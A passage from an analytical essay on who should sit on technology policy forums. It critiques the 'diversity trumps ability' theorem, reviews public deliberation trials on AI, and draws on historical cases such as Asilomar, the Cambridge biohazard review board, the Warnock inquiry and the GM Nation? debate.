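The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem establishes little. She imagines six procedures, one for each face of a die. A team picked by fifty throws has about a 99.9% chance of including all six. A team with all six always finds the best answer, because the theorem assumes that some procedure can improve on any other answer. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best procedure, so the "best fifty" are identical and get stuck wherever one of them would. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with copies of one member. Thompson points out that ten copies of a procedure for painting a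 house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people probably wouldn't do.

She also found a counterexample to the published theorem that applies when two answers can be equally good. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem, but she considers the repaired version trivial. When she reran the simulation, she got the same result as Hong and Page. But teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random team. She therefore attributed the result to randomness, which is known to improve many search methods, rather than to diversity.

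The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and argued that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Her main complaint, however, is that the theorem is trivial, which could be true even if the theorem is valid.

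*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when. The result depends heavily on the random landscape, where neighbouring points have unrelated values, so doing well on one landscape gives a search method no advantage on another. On smoother landscapes, where similar answers have similar values, teams of the best performers do better than diverse teams. Enlarging the pool of search methods then shifts the advantage back to diverse teams.

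Applying the theorem to politics requires further assumptions. Landemore has said that, where its conditions hold, a random group of people who think differently beats "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that this follows only because the theorem assumes a group of Einsteins does no better than one Einstein. The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way. Members of an assembly on AI would disagree about what a good answer is, and that disagreement is partly the reason to convene an assembly.

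Romaniega then proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity. It assumes that one member of the diverse team can make one answer worse, and that the search ends if two members keep undoing each other's changes. Because such a small change in assumptions reverses the conclusion, neither theorem is a sound basis for designing a policy forum.

A simpler argument for a mixed panel is that some people know relevant things that the specialists don't, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. That is a reason to invite those people, but the case for choosing panel members by lot has to rest mainly on values and legitimacy.

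### Trials of public deliberation on AI

Companies, campaigners and one government have asked members of the public to deliberate on AI, or at least to vote on one another's ideas about it.

| Trial | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, in small online groups | Meta held forums on generative AI |
| Risk ranking with OpenAI, June 2023 | 1,000 Americans online, six of whom then met OpenAI | OpenAI replied in writing |
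| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans online | Anthropic trained a test model on the result |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, testing ways to gather public input | OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 randomly selected people in Britain | The panel proposed actions for government, industry and academia |
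| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Researchers published the results |
| Taiwan's assembly on online fraud, 2024 | About 450 people, in online groups of about ten | Parliament passed a law on scam advertising |

Almost none of these trials could show whether citizens decide better than experts, because the organisers didn't compare the public's answers with the experts' or with a known correct answer. Collective Constitutional AI came closest. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked participants to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and compared it with another trained on rules its staff had written.

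The model trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers in some areas, which Landemore takes as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. Anthropic also found that the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. These results are encouraging, but they compare only two models on a few measures, and staff had to turn the public's suggestions into principles suitable for training. The Odyssean Institute, which designs methods for public deliberation, adds that the rules influenced only part of the training, so participants had to accept every other choice the company had made.

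The institute also doubts that participants knew enough about the task. It cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient", which give engineers little guidance, and blames the organisers for not explaining what language models can and can't do. People voted without first hearing evidence, so they had few opportunities to learn or reconsider.

The exercise with OpenAI had the same weakness. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 people, recruited to match the US population, repeatedly chose between pairs of statements about making AI safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, yet the five most popular all came from participants. This suggests the organisers had missed some of what mattered to people, or at least how to express it. Participants cared more about good oversight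 than about any specific risk. The most popular statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying on something they don't understand is "a huge concern".

Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI, where one learned that he couldn't teach a chatbot new traits just by talking to it. He had been ranking its risks with a mistaken idea of how it worked. A critic could say that this makes his ranking worthless, but it also supports the public's top priority, and about an hour of conversation corrected the mistake.

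Meta's forums provide better evidence about how people change their minds. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran them with Meta, asks people the same questions before and after they read briefing materials and talk in small groups. After the 2023 forum on generative AI, participants viewed the technology's effects somewhat more favourably than before. This change doesn't show that their views became more accurate. An organiser with a commercial interest in AI would also be wise to let its critics write part of the briefing.

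The People's Panel was much smaller, with only 11 people. Davies and Tennison's organisation, Connected by Data, brought them together at the time of the Bletchley summit to learn about AI governance and make recommendations. In *The Participatory Turn*, Davies and Tennison (2025) say the panel proved that the public can contribute at the pace of AI policy, which partly answers the objection that assemblies are too slow. But 11 people can't represent a country, and the governments meeting at Bletchley had not promised to follow their advice. By February 2025, Davies and Tennison conceded that such activities had "remained firmly on the margin".

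Taiwan's assembly is the most likely to have influenced a law. In March 2024, after a wave of online advertisements used faked images of famous people to promote fraudulent investments, the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 of the people who volunteered to mirror the population. They met online for a day, and software helped to run and summarise the discussions. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers' identities and to be liable for losses if they failed to do so. In July the legislature passed a law with similar requirements.

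The law came four months after the assembly, which is faster than most legislation. But the ministry had called the assembly because it already wanted to act, and few people would defend investment scams. The participants gave the government more leverage against the platforms and helped it choose remedies, but their advice might have had less effect if they had opposed what ministers wanted. The assembly also dealt with only one use of AI, so its success is weak evidence about whether a government would let citizens stop a company from training a more powerful model.

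Exercises since then have mostly gathered opinions rather than encouraged people to deliberate. According to Landemore, in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot in 159 countries within a week. The users described how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but they didn't hear one another's arguments. That August, OpenAI published a comparison of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI found broad agreement and changed parts of the document where people disagreed, but declined or postponed other changes.

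OpenAI's 2025 exercise thus had a more traceable effect than its 2023 grants, even though its participants didn't deliberate. Anthropic made less use of its earlier trial. It added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its 2024 Claude 3 models, but wrote its January 2026 constitution without the public. In 2025, Stanford's lab set up a forum on AI agents with Meta, Oracle, PayPal and others to try to widen sponsorship beyond a single company.

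### Public input that changes little

Many people who favour public participation suspect that companies and officials use it to make decisions look more democratic than they are. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext gives several reasons for this suspicion in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. AI companies choose the questions, often leaving out the most important ones, and they don't have to act on the answers. Some of their exercises have used narrow samples or excluded people who knew nothing about AI. She still considers the experiments useful to build on, but asks whether an organisation can commission its own democratic oversight.

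OpenAI had promised only to take part in the discussion of the 2023 risk ranking and respond to the report, so it could keep its promise without changing its plans. In its reply, the company agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, but mostly listed work it was already doing. Participants at the 2025 symposium that Davies and Tennison helped organise raised a similar doubt about Meta, questioning whether its governance team could turn its large experiments into meaningful change.

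Organisers can also filter out the strongest objections before anyone votes. In the ranking exercise, they wanted results that could guide tests of AI systems, so they removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". People who wanted companies to stop building AI then had no such statement to choose. The finding that people cared least about excessive regulation therefore can't show how many would have gone further than regulation.

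*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) calls this sort of filtering a "legibility trap". Public agencies account for participation through records such as attendance counts and coded comments. Objections to a system's existence rarely fit the categories they use, so agencies can document extensive consultation while leaving out the views that would constrain them most. Better facilitators wouldn't solve this, because agencies choose the categories before the meeting starts.

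The argument is based on 22 documents about three American uses of AI. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county said it had sought the community's input, including at six meetings about the project. But the outsiders named in its records were mainly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. No document lists the families who would be scored among the participants. The official records also don't show the county considering these families' objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

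Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents testified against it in September 2020, and one of them, Tawana Petty, said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before police acquire new surveillance technology, but it allows exceptions in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

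However, the Detroit council may have understood Petty's objection and disagreed with it, rather than ignored it. One councillor defended the contract on behalf of crime victims, who also had a claim to be heard. Official records can also miss private conversations that changed an official's mind. Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases for contrast, so the cases can show how input gets lost but not how often.

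Pandey and Saxena's claim is about AI systems that public agencies run themselves, so it is compatible with what happened in Taiwan, where the assembly's nonbinding recommendations led to action. The Taiwanese government was regulating private platforms, and officials accept advice more easily when it constrains someone else.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher quoted by the Odyssean Institute, considers efforts to democratise AI expensive and morally short-sighted, and would rather make existing agencies more democratic. This would avoid the problem of powerless assemblies, since agencies already have some power. But the residents of Allegheny County might object that an existing agency failed to include them.

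Pandey and Saxena's third case, Oakland in California, had more success because its residents had won legal powers, through years of local campaigning, before the city consulted them about any particular system. The council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission is independent of the police, the city must justify each purchase, and officials must report every year on how the technology is used. The trials run by AI companies gave participants no comparable powers, and a company can stop consulting them whenever it chooses.

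Even these powers are hard to use without staff. Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

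## What gene splicing, embryo research and GM crops showed

Most public exercises on AI are less than five years old, so it is too early to say whether their results will last. Gene splicing, embryo research and genetically modified (GM) crops are decades old, and all three alarmed people when they were new. Scientists or officials set up forums to decide what to do about them, and the membership differed greatly from one forum to the next.

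### Asilomar, 1975

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from one organism to DNA from another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut, with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to warn him against using "a bug that grows in your gut" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers to pause some kinds of gene splicing, and the researchers complied.

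The pause ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering such experiments, experts on the hazards, and others the session chairs had picked.

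In a show of hands at the Asilomar Conference, an overwhelming majority agreed that most gene-splicing research could go ahead with safeguards. The Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference sets out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. For the safest work, laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking were enough. The most dangerous work required air locks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, and any with batches of more than 10 litres if the organisms might make something harmful.

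The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling the subject a very serious issue and then ruled out discussing it. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military use. Berg removed this call and wrote instead that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

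The Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme based on gene splicing. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, might have raised the subject, but he wasn't there. His presence probably wouldn't have changed anything, since the Soviet government continued the programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons.

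*CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the scientists more broadly, for also excluding ethics and reducing the whole matter to the risks they knew best. The claim about ethics is a little too strong, because the programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the statement that came out of the meeting is almost entirely about containment. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The meeting was hardly secret, since 21 journalists were present, so his complaint is stronger as a criticism of who was invited.

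Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but nobody from the group attended. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, said that most people read the group's document and threw it away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought that sending "one left guy" to a conference of 150 people would have been a set-up. A single critic can make a large forum look balanced while having little chance of changing the result.

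The conference's conclusions had no legal force, but in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, based its guidelines largely on them. Congress never passed a law on the subject. In 2008 Berg defended Asilomar, saying it had let geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health. His critics object to that standard because it assumes scientists may do whatever isn't physically dangerous.

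For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, different organisers tried to do better. They invited 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The agenda this time included biological weapons and AI, as the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* shows. Participants drafted 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology. But one young invitee wrote, in an account published by the campaign site GMWatch, that most of those present in effect worked in biotechnology.

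### The Cambridge review board, 1976–1977

While the NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a "P3" laboratory for gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. P3 was the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Harvard had announced a public meeting about the laboratory in the classified ads of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June 1976 another newspaper ran a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard".

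The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings and warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The episode resembled the start of an availability cascade, to which the scientists' own caution had contributed. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the researchers' voluntary pause as an admission that the work was dangerous.

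The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on it. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)) that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought it would become a contest to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because a dispute among scientists had brought the issue to the city and he expected few knowledgeable scientists to be undecided.

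Sullivan chose residents instead. They included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had done research in biology, but several knew a good deal about health. They were not a random sample, since Sullivan had approached them himself. One member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People.

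Like a jury, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Experiments in P3 laboratories would have to use an especially weak strain of *E. coli*, researchers would have their health monitored, and a city committee would oversee the work. Experiments that needed the highest level of containment would not be allowed in Cambridge.

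Scientists on both sides praised the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, on the board's "sober judgement". Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule on weak bacteria would have been strict enough for the next risk level up. In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. He then joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

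Some scientists were unhappy. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, though this was partly because Harvard hadn't finished building its own.

The Cambridge case is good evidence that people without a research background can follow a technical dispute if they have enough time and hear both sides. It is weaker evidence that they decide better than experts, because the participants there mostly accepted rules that experts had already written.

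The board didn't widen the question either. It said the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering were beyond its charge, and Sullivan had asked it only about public health in the city. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, says the debate left out deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. So the scientists at Asilomar and the citizens of Cambridge omitted some of the same subjects. The Cambridge board did so because of its instructions, which would have limited a panel of philosophers just as much.

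### Why companies came to like the rules

Cambridge nearly lost its law in 1978, when the council passed another ordinance that inadvertently repealed it. By 1979 the oversight committee had too few members to enforce anything. The repeal was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city, asked about the rules.

Biogen had considered other places. In internal documents that Scheffler examined, the company acknowledged that Cambridge was stricter than elsewhere in the country, but concluded that "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding communities were uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, faced that uncertainty when it chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on gene splicing. About 200 worried residents came to a meeting, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up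 on the site.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected only to reapplying for its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. When the board reconvened, it found that many homes and businesses near the site relied on wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. National guidelines for laboratories could hardly have accounted for these pipes. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer, and in April 1981 the council passed a revised law by eight votes to one.

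None of this ended public fear. A former member of the review board said at one of the Biogen hearings that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". But by the spring of 1982, nobody came to object when the company asked to expand. A few weeks later, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president still sampled water from the sewers.

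By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, many of them copied from Cambridge. The city's committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies hold its permits. The review board may not explain the industry's success, because Biogen's advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and might have come anyway. The city also needed money. The head of the Genetics Institute said that before a vote in 1982, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there for its jobs and taxes. The councillors may have changed their minds more because of the city's budget than because of the citizens' board's findings.

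### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. IVF also made it possible to experiment on human embryos. In July 1982 the British government set up an inquiry into embryo research under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher. It asked the inquiry to consider the "social, ethical and legal implications", the kind of question that Asilomar and Cambridge had put aside. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, describes a "broad based" membership that included doctors, lawyers and people with experience of family policy and child care.

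The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, acknowledges that the subject raised "fundamental moral, and often religious, questions". The committee proposed allowing licensed research on embryos, but only during their first 14 days of development. Around then, the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Biologists can say when this happens, but they can't show that research should stop there. People who think an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation reject the compromise. The limit's practical advantage is that an inspector can tell whether a laboratory has kept to it.

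The UK Parliament took six years to turn the committee's proposals into law. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* makes it an offence to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can allow an embryo to be kept beyond 14 days. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, whose members serve for up to three years at a time.

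As passed in 1990, the Act barred doctors from serving as chairman or deputy chairman of the authority, along with anyone who had worked with embryos or helped to fund research on them. People from these groups had to make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. The first appointments included a professor of genetics and a specialist in reproductive medicine, according to Hansard's *Human fertilisation and embryology*.

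This addresses the problem of expertise more precisely than either American forum did. The minimum ensures that the regulator understands what it is licensing, and the maximum prevents the professions from outvoting everyone else on their own work. Professional members can still persuade the others, though, because lay members may have few other people to ask.

The 14-day limit has lasted for decades. Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule* describes the Warnock report, almost 34 years after its publication, as the basis for law on IVF and embryo research "the world over". The trust was not neutral, since Warnock was its patron, but the legal scholar Emma Cave also concludes that the report has held up well (Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*). The committee's mixed membership may have helped. But until 2016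 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to two weeks, so for most of that time the limit barely restricted researchers.

The technical side of the system became outdated faster. A parliamentary committee later reviewed the 1990 Act and found its foundations sound. But Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws* reports that the committee thought the law and the regulator were struggling to keep up with changes in technology, medical practice and social attitudes. This fits the idea that a society can settle how far research may go for a generation at a time, while the detailed rules need more frequent review. The value judgements also need revisiting eventually, though, because the committee included social attitudes among the changes.

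### "GM Nation?", 2003

Asilomar's summary statement warned in one sentence that large-scale use of gene splicing in agriculture might cause serious problems. The participants went no further into releasing modified organisms on purpose, and two decades later GM crops set off a dispute over it. Britons bought GM tomato paste and cheese without much fuss in the mid-1990s, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*, but public concern then grew.

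The government responded by sponsoring a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Anyone could attend the meetings, which took place in the summer of 2003. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) were the debate's official evaluators and were independent of the government. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, they explain that the government promised to take lay views into account along with those of its expert advisers.

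The open meetings drew committed opponents. Organisers also recruited groups of people who hadn't been involved in the issue, and these groups were much less certain. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports an interview survey of a representative sample of 1,363 people aged 15 and over, carried out just after the debate. The results suggest whether the open meetings or the recruited groups were closer to the country as a whole.

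| View | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| Opposed GM food | 36% |
| Supported GM food | 13% |
| Neither supported nor opposed it | 39% |
| Thought too little was known about long-term effects on health | 85% |
| Thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries | 56% |
| Wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food | 79% |

Self-selection can make a divided country look almost unanimous. If opponents, at 36% of the population, were twenty times as likely as everyone else to come to a meeting, they would fill about 92% of the seats (20 × 0.36 ÷ (20 × 0.36 + 0.64)). An official who counted hands would conclude that nearly everybody opposed GM food, even though the largest group in the survey hadn't taken a side.

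The meetings may still have had value. People who have studied a subject for years because they oppose it may raise objections that a random sample would miss. Horlick-Jones and colleagues concluded that, despite several imperfections, the debate produced widespread interest and thoughtful discussion of complex matters. Officials can use an open meeting to collect arguments, as long as they don't treat it as a poll.

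In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, under conditions, and refused GM beet and oilseed rape. It based the distinction mainly on field trials of how the crops affected wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks, so the approval never led to a commercial crop. Campaigners could see this as a victory, and the government could say it had followed the science. The debate probably made ministers more cautious, but they also had the trial results, and it is hard to tell how much each influenced them.

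### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the sheep farmers of Cumbria had no forum. Officials restricted the sale of their sheep because radioactive caesium had fallen on the hills, and advised them using a mistaken model of how caesium behaves in upland soil. Caesium soon binds to clay, but in the peat of the fells the grass can still take it up, and the sheep keep eating it.

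The scientists also ignored the farmers when they designed an experiment. They confined sheep to a test plot, although penned sheep don't graze or thrive as they do on open hillside. As Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* notes, the results bore no relation to normal conditions, which any of the farmers could have predicted.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne drew the wider conclusion that people's response to scientific advice depends largely on whether they trust the institutions giving it, and that this trust depends on how those institutions have treated them. The farmers who doubted the official advice had watched the scientists make mistakes about things the farmers knew first-hand, so their doubt wasn't simply a failure to understand the advice.

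The restrictions lasted 26 years. Nisbet, in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, calls the government's first response flawed and bureaucratic, but also describes how officials, independent scientists and farmers gradually learned to work together. The farmers needed the scientists too, because they couldn't measure the caesium in a lamb without their instruments. Listening more closely to the farmers in 1986 would have led to a better experiment and perhaps less anger, but it wouldn't have removed the caesium. The length of the restrictions is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by ignoring the farmers.

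### What the cases can't prove

People with opposite views on participation tell these histories as stories about who should be included, but the forums differed in much more than their members.

| Forum | Who picked the members | Question | Who acted on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | The scientists who organised it | How to contain the risks of gene splicing | The NIH, in 1976 |
| Cambridge board | The city manager | Whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city | The city council, in 1977 |
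| Warnock Committee | The government | What limits and safeguards embryo research and IVF needed | Parliament, in 1990 |
| "GM Nation?" | Nobody for the open meetings, organisers for the recruited groups | What people thought about growing GM crops | Ministers, in 2004, alongside other evidence |

Even if the forums differed in only four ways, with two possible values for each, there would be 16 combinations, and at most four have occurred. That is too few to isolate the effect of membership. Asilomar and Cambridge are the closest comparison, since they dealt with the same technology within two years of each other. But the Cambridge board started with guidelines that had grown out of Asilomar, so its success depended partly on the experts who had met earlier.

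Writers also choose these cases because they know the outcomes. Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate gene splicing before Cambridge did, but few people cite it. Even if lay boards did well only half the time, someone looking back over twenty of them would find about ten successes to write about.

Gene splicing makes it hard to judge which kind of forum is better at preventing a disaster, mainly because it turned out to be much safer than many people had feared. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has been linked to it anywhere. Asilomar and the Cambridge board both allowed the research with precautions and now look wise, but a forum that had carelessly approved everything might look wise too. To compare forums, historians would need cases in which the danger was real and some forums missed it.

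Claims about what a different membership would have achieved are even harder to check. Civil Beat's *Experts Alone Can’t Handle AI* uses Asilomar to argue for giving the public a say over AI. It suggests wider participation in 1975 would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. Patients at Asilomar might well have asked who would be able to pay. But the price of those treatments also depends on half a century of later decisions about patents, insurance and drug companies, which nobody at the conference had the power to make.

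## Who has sat on AI policy forums, and what the forums produced

AI policy has had many more forums than gene splicing did, and most have met since 2023. The table covers those where governments took advice or made agreements. It leaves out the People's Panel and the exercises companies ran themselves.

| Forum | Date | Who held seats | Open or closed | What came out | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
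| Australian consultation | June–August 2023 | 447 published submissions: 36% from individuals, 24% from firms, 15% from research bodies, 15% from non-profits | Open | Interim response, temporary expert group | No |
| Senator Schumer's AI Insight Forums | September–December 2023 | More than 150 guests over nine sessions, including executives, academics and union leaders | Closed | Roadmap by four senators | No |
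| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with developers, researchers and some campaign groups | Closed | Joint declaration, agreement on testing | No |
| Colombian consultation | January–February 2024 | 73 replies: 58% from academia, 25% from the private sector | Open | National AI roadmap | No |
| US consultation on open models | February–March 2024 | 326 comments: 74% from individuals, 9% from firms, 8% from research bodies | Open | Report to the White House | No |
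| EU code of practice | September 2024–July 2025 | 13 independent experts as chairs, about 1,000 participants | Open to applicants | Code for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but backed by a binding law |
| President's science council | Since March 2026 | Mostly technology executives and investors | By appointment | Report on AI risk, commissioned in October | No |
| UN scientific panel | 2026 | 40 experts serving as individuals | By appointment | Regular reports on the evidence | No |
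| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | UN member states, with other groups attending | Partly open | Discussion | No |
| White House lunch | 29 September 2026 | Guest list of 31: 19 from industry and investment, 12 officials | Closed | Accord signed by six companies | No |
| White House task force | Since October 2026 | Senior officials, with a few outside participants | Closed | Report due in February 2027 | No |

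### Bletchley, the Senate and the European code

The British government chose the guests at Bletchley and the subject, the danger from the most capable models. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh objected that well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, were already drawing attention to that danger. He wanted the government to use its influence on behalf of people with less influence, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for $2 an hour or less. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European campaign groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers lobbying on all issues and the second covers only one fund. Marsh did see value in one result, the companies' agreement to give governments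 a role in testing models before release.

Seven weeks before Bletchley, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a series of closed forums with a wider mix of guests. The head of America's largest union federation and several civil rights advocates attended the first session with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Schumer asked who thought government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap that called for spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left most of the regulation to Senate committees. Congress did not go on to pass a general law on AI.

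The EU, by contrast, passed its AI Act first, with duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and then asked 13 independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet those duties. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. Campaigners complained that the model makers also got separate meetings with the experts. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act.

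### Who answered when governments asked the public

The three national consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied were open to everyone, but very few people replied. The United States received about one comment per million inhabitants, Colombia slightly more, and Australia about 19.

Most of the American comments came from individuals, which makes the consultation look as though it reached more of the general public than it did. The figures count both a software developer who builds on open models and a worried parent as individuals. Aaronson and Moreno judged that the replies came from insiders with a stake in whether companies release their models openly. The agency had announced the consultation at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, and it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. A third of the individuals stayed anonymous, and this group strongly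 favoured open release.

Colombia's ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened and gave people nine days to reply. It didn't attach the draft to its announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Only one of the 73 replies came from someone the researchers classed simply as an individual. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders, so the groups that sent most of the replies had a second chance to comment.

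Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204 over two months, though it didn't publish who attended. During the same period, an official inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

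Officials were vague about what they did with the answers. Six days before the comment period closed, Alan Davidson, the head of the American agency, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its technical staff had worked relevant comments into the final plan, though the plan didn't show where. Australia's response was more specific and answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the country's insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others. Australia also set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024.

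As many commenters had wanted, the American agency's final report advised against restricting open models for the time being. That doesn't show the comments influenced it, because officials who already favoured open models could have written the same report without reading them. The public seems to doubt that consultations in general have much influence. In a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people across the OECD's mostly rich member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

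### Citizens at the United Nations

The UN has two separate AI bodies. The scientific panel assesses research, and governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules for companies.

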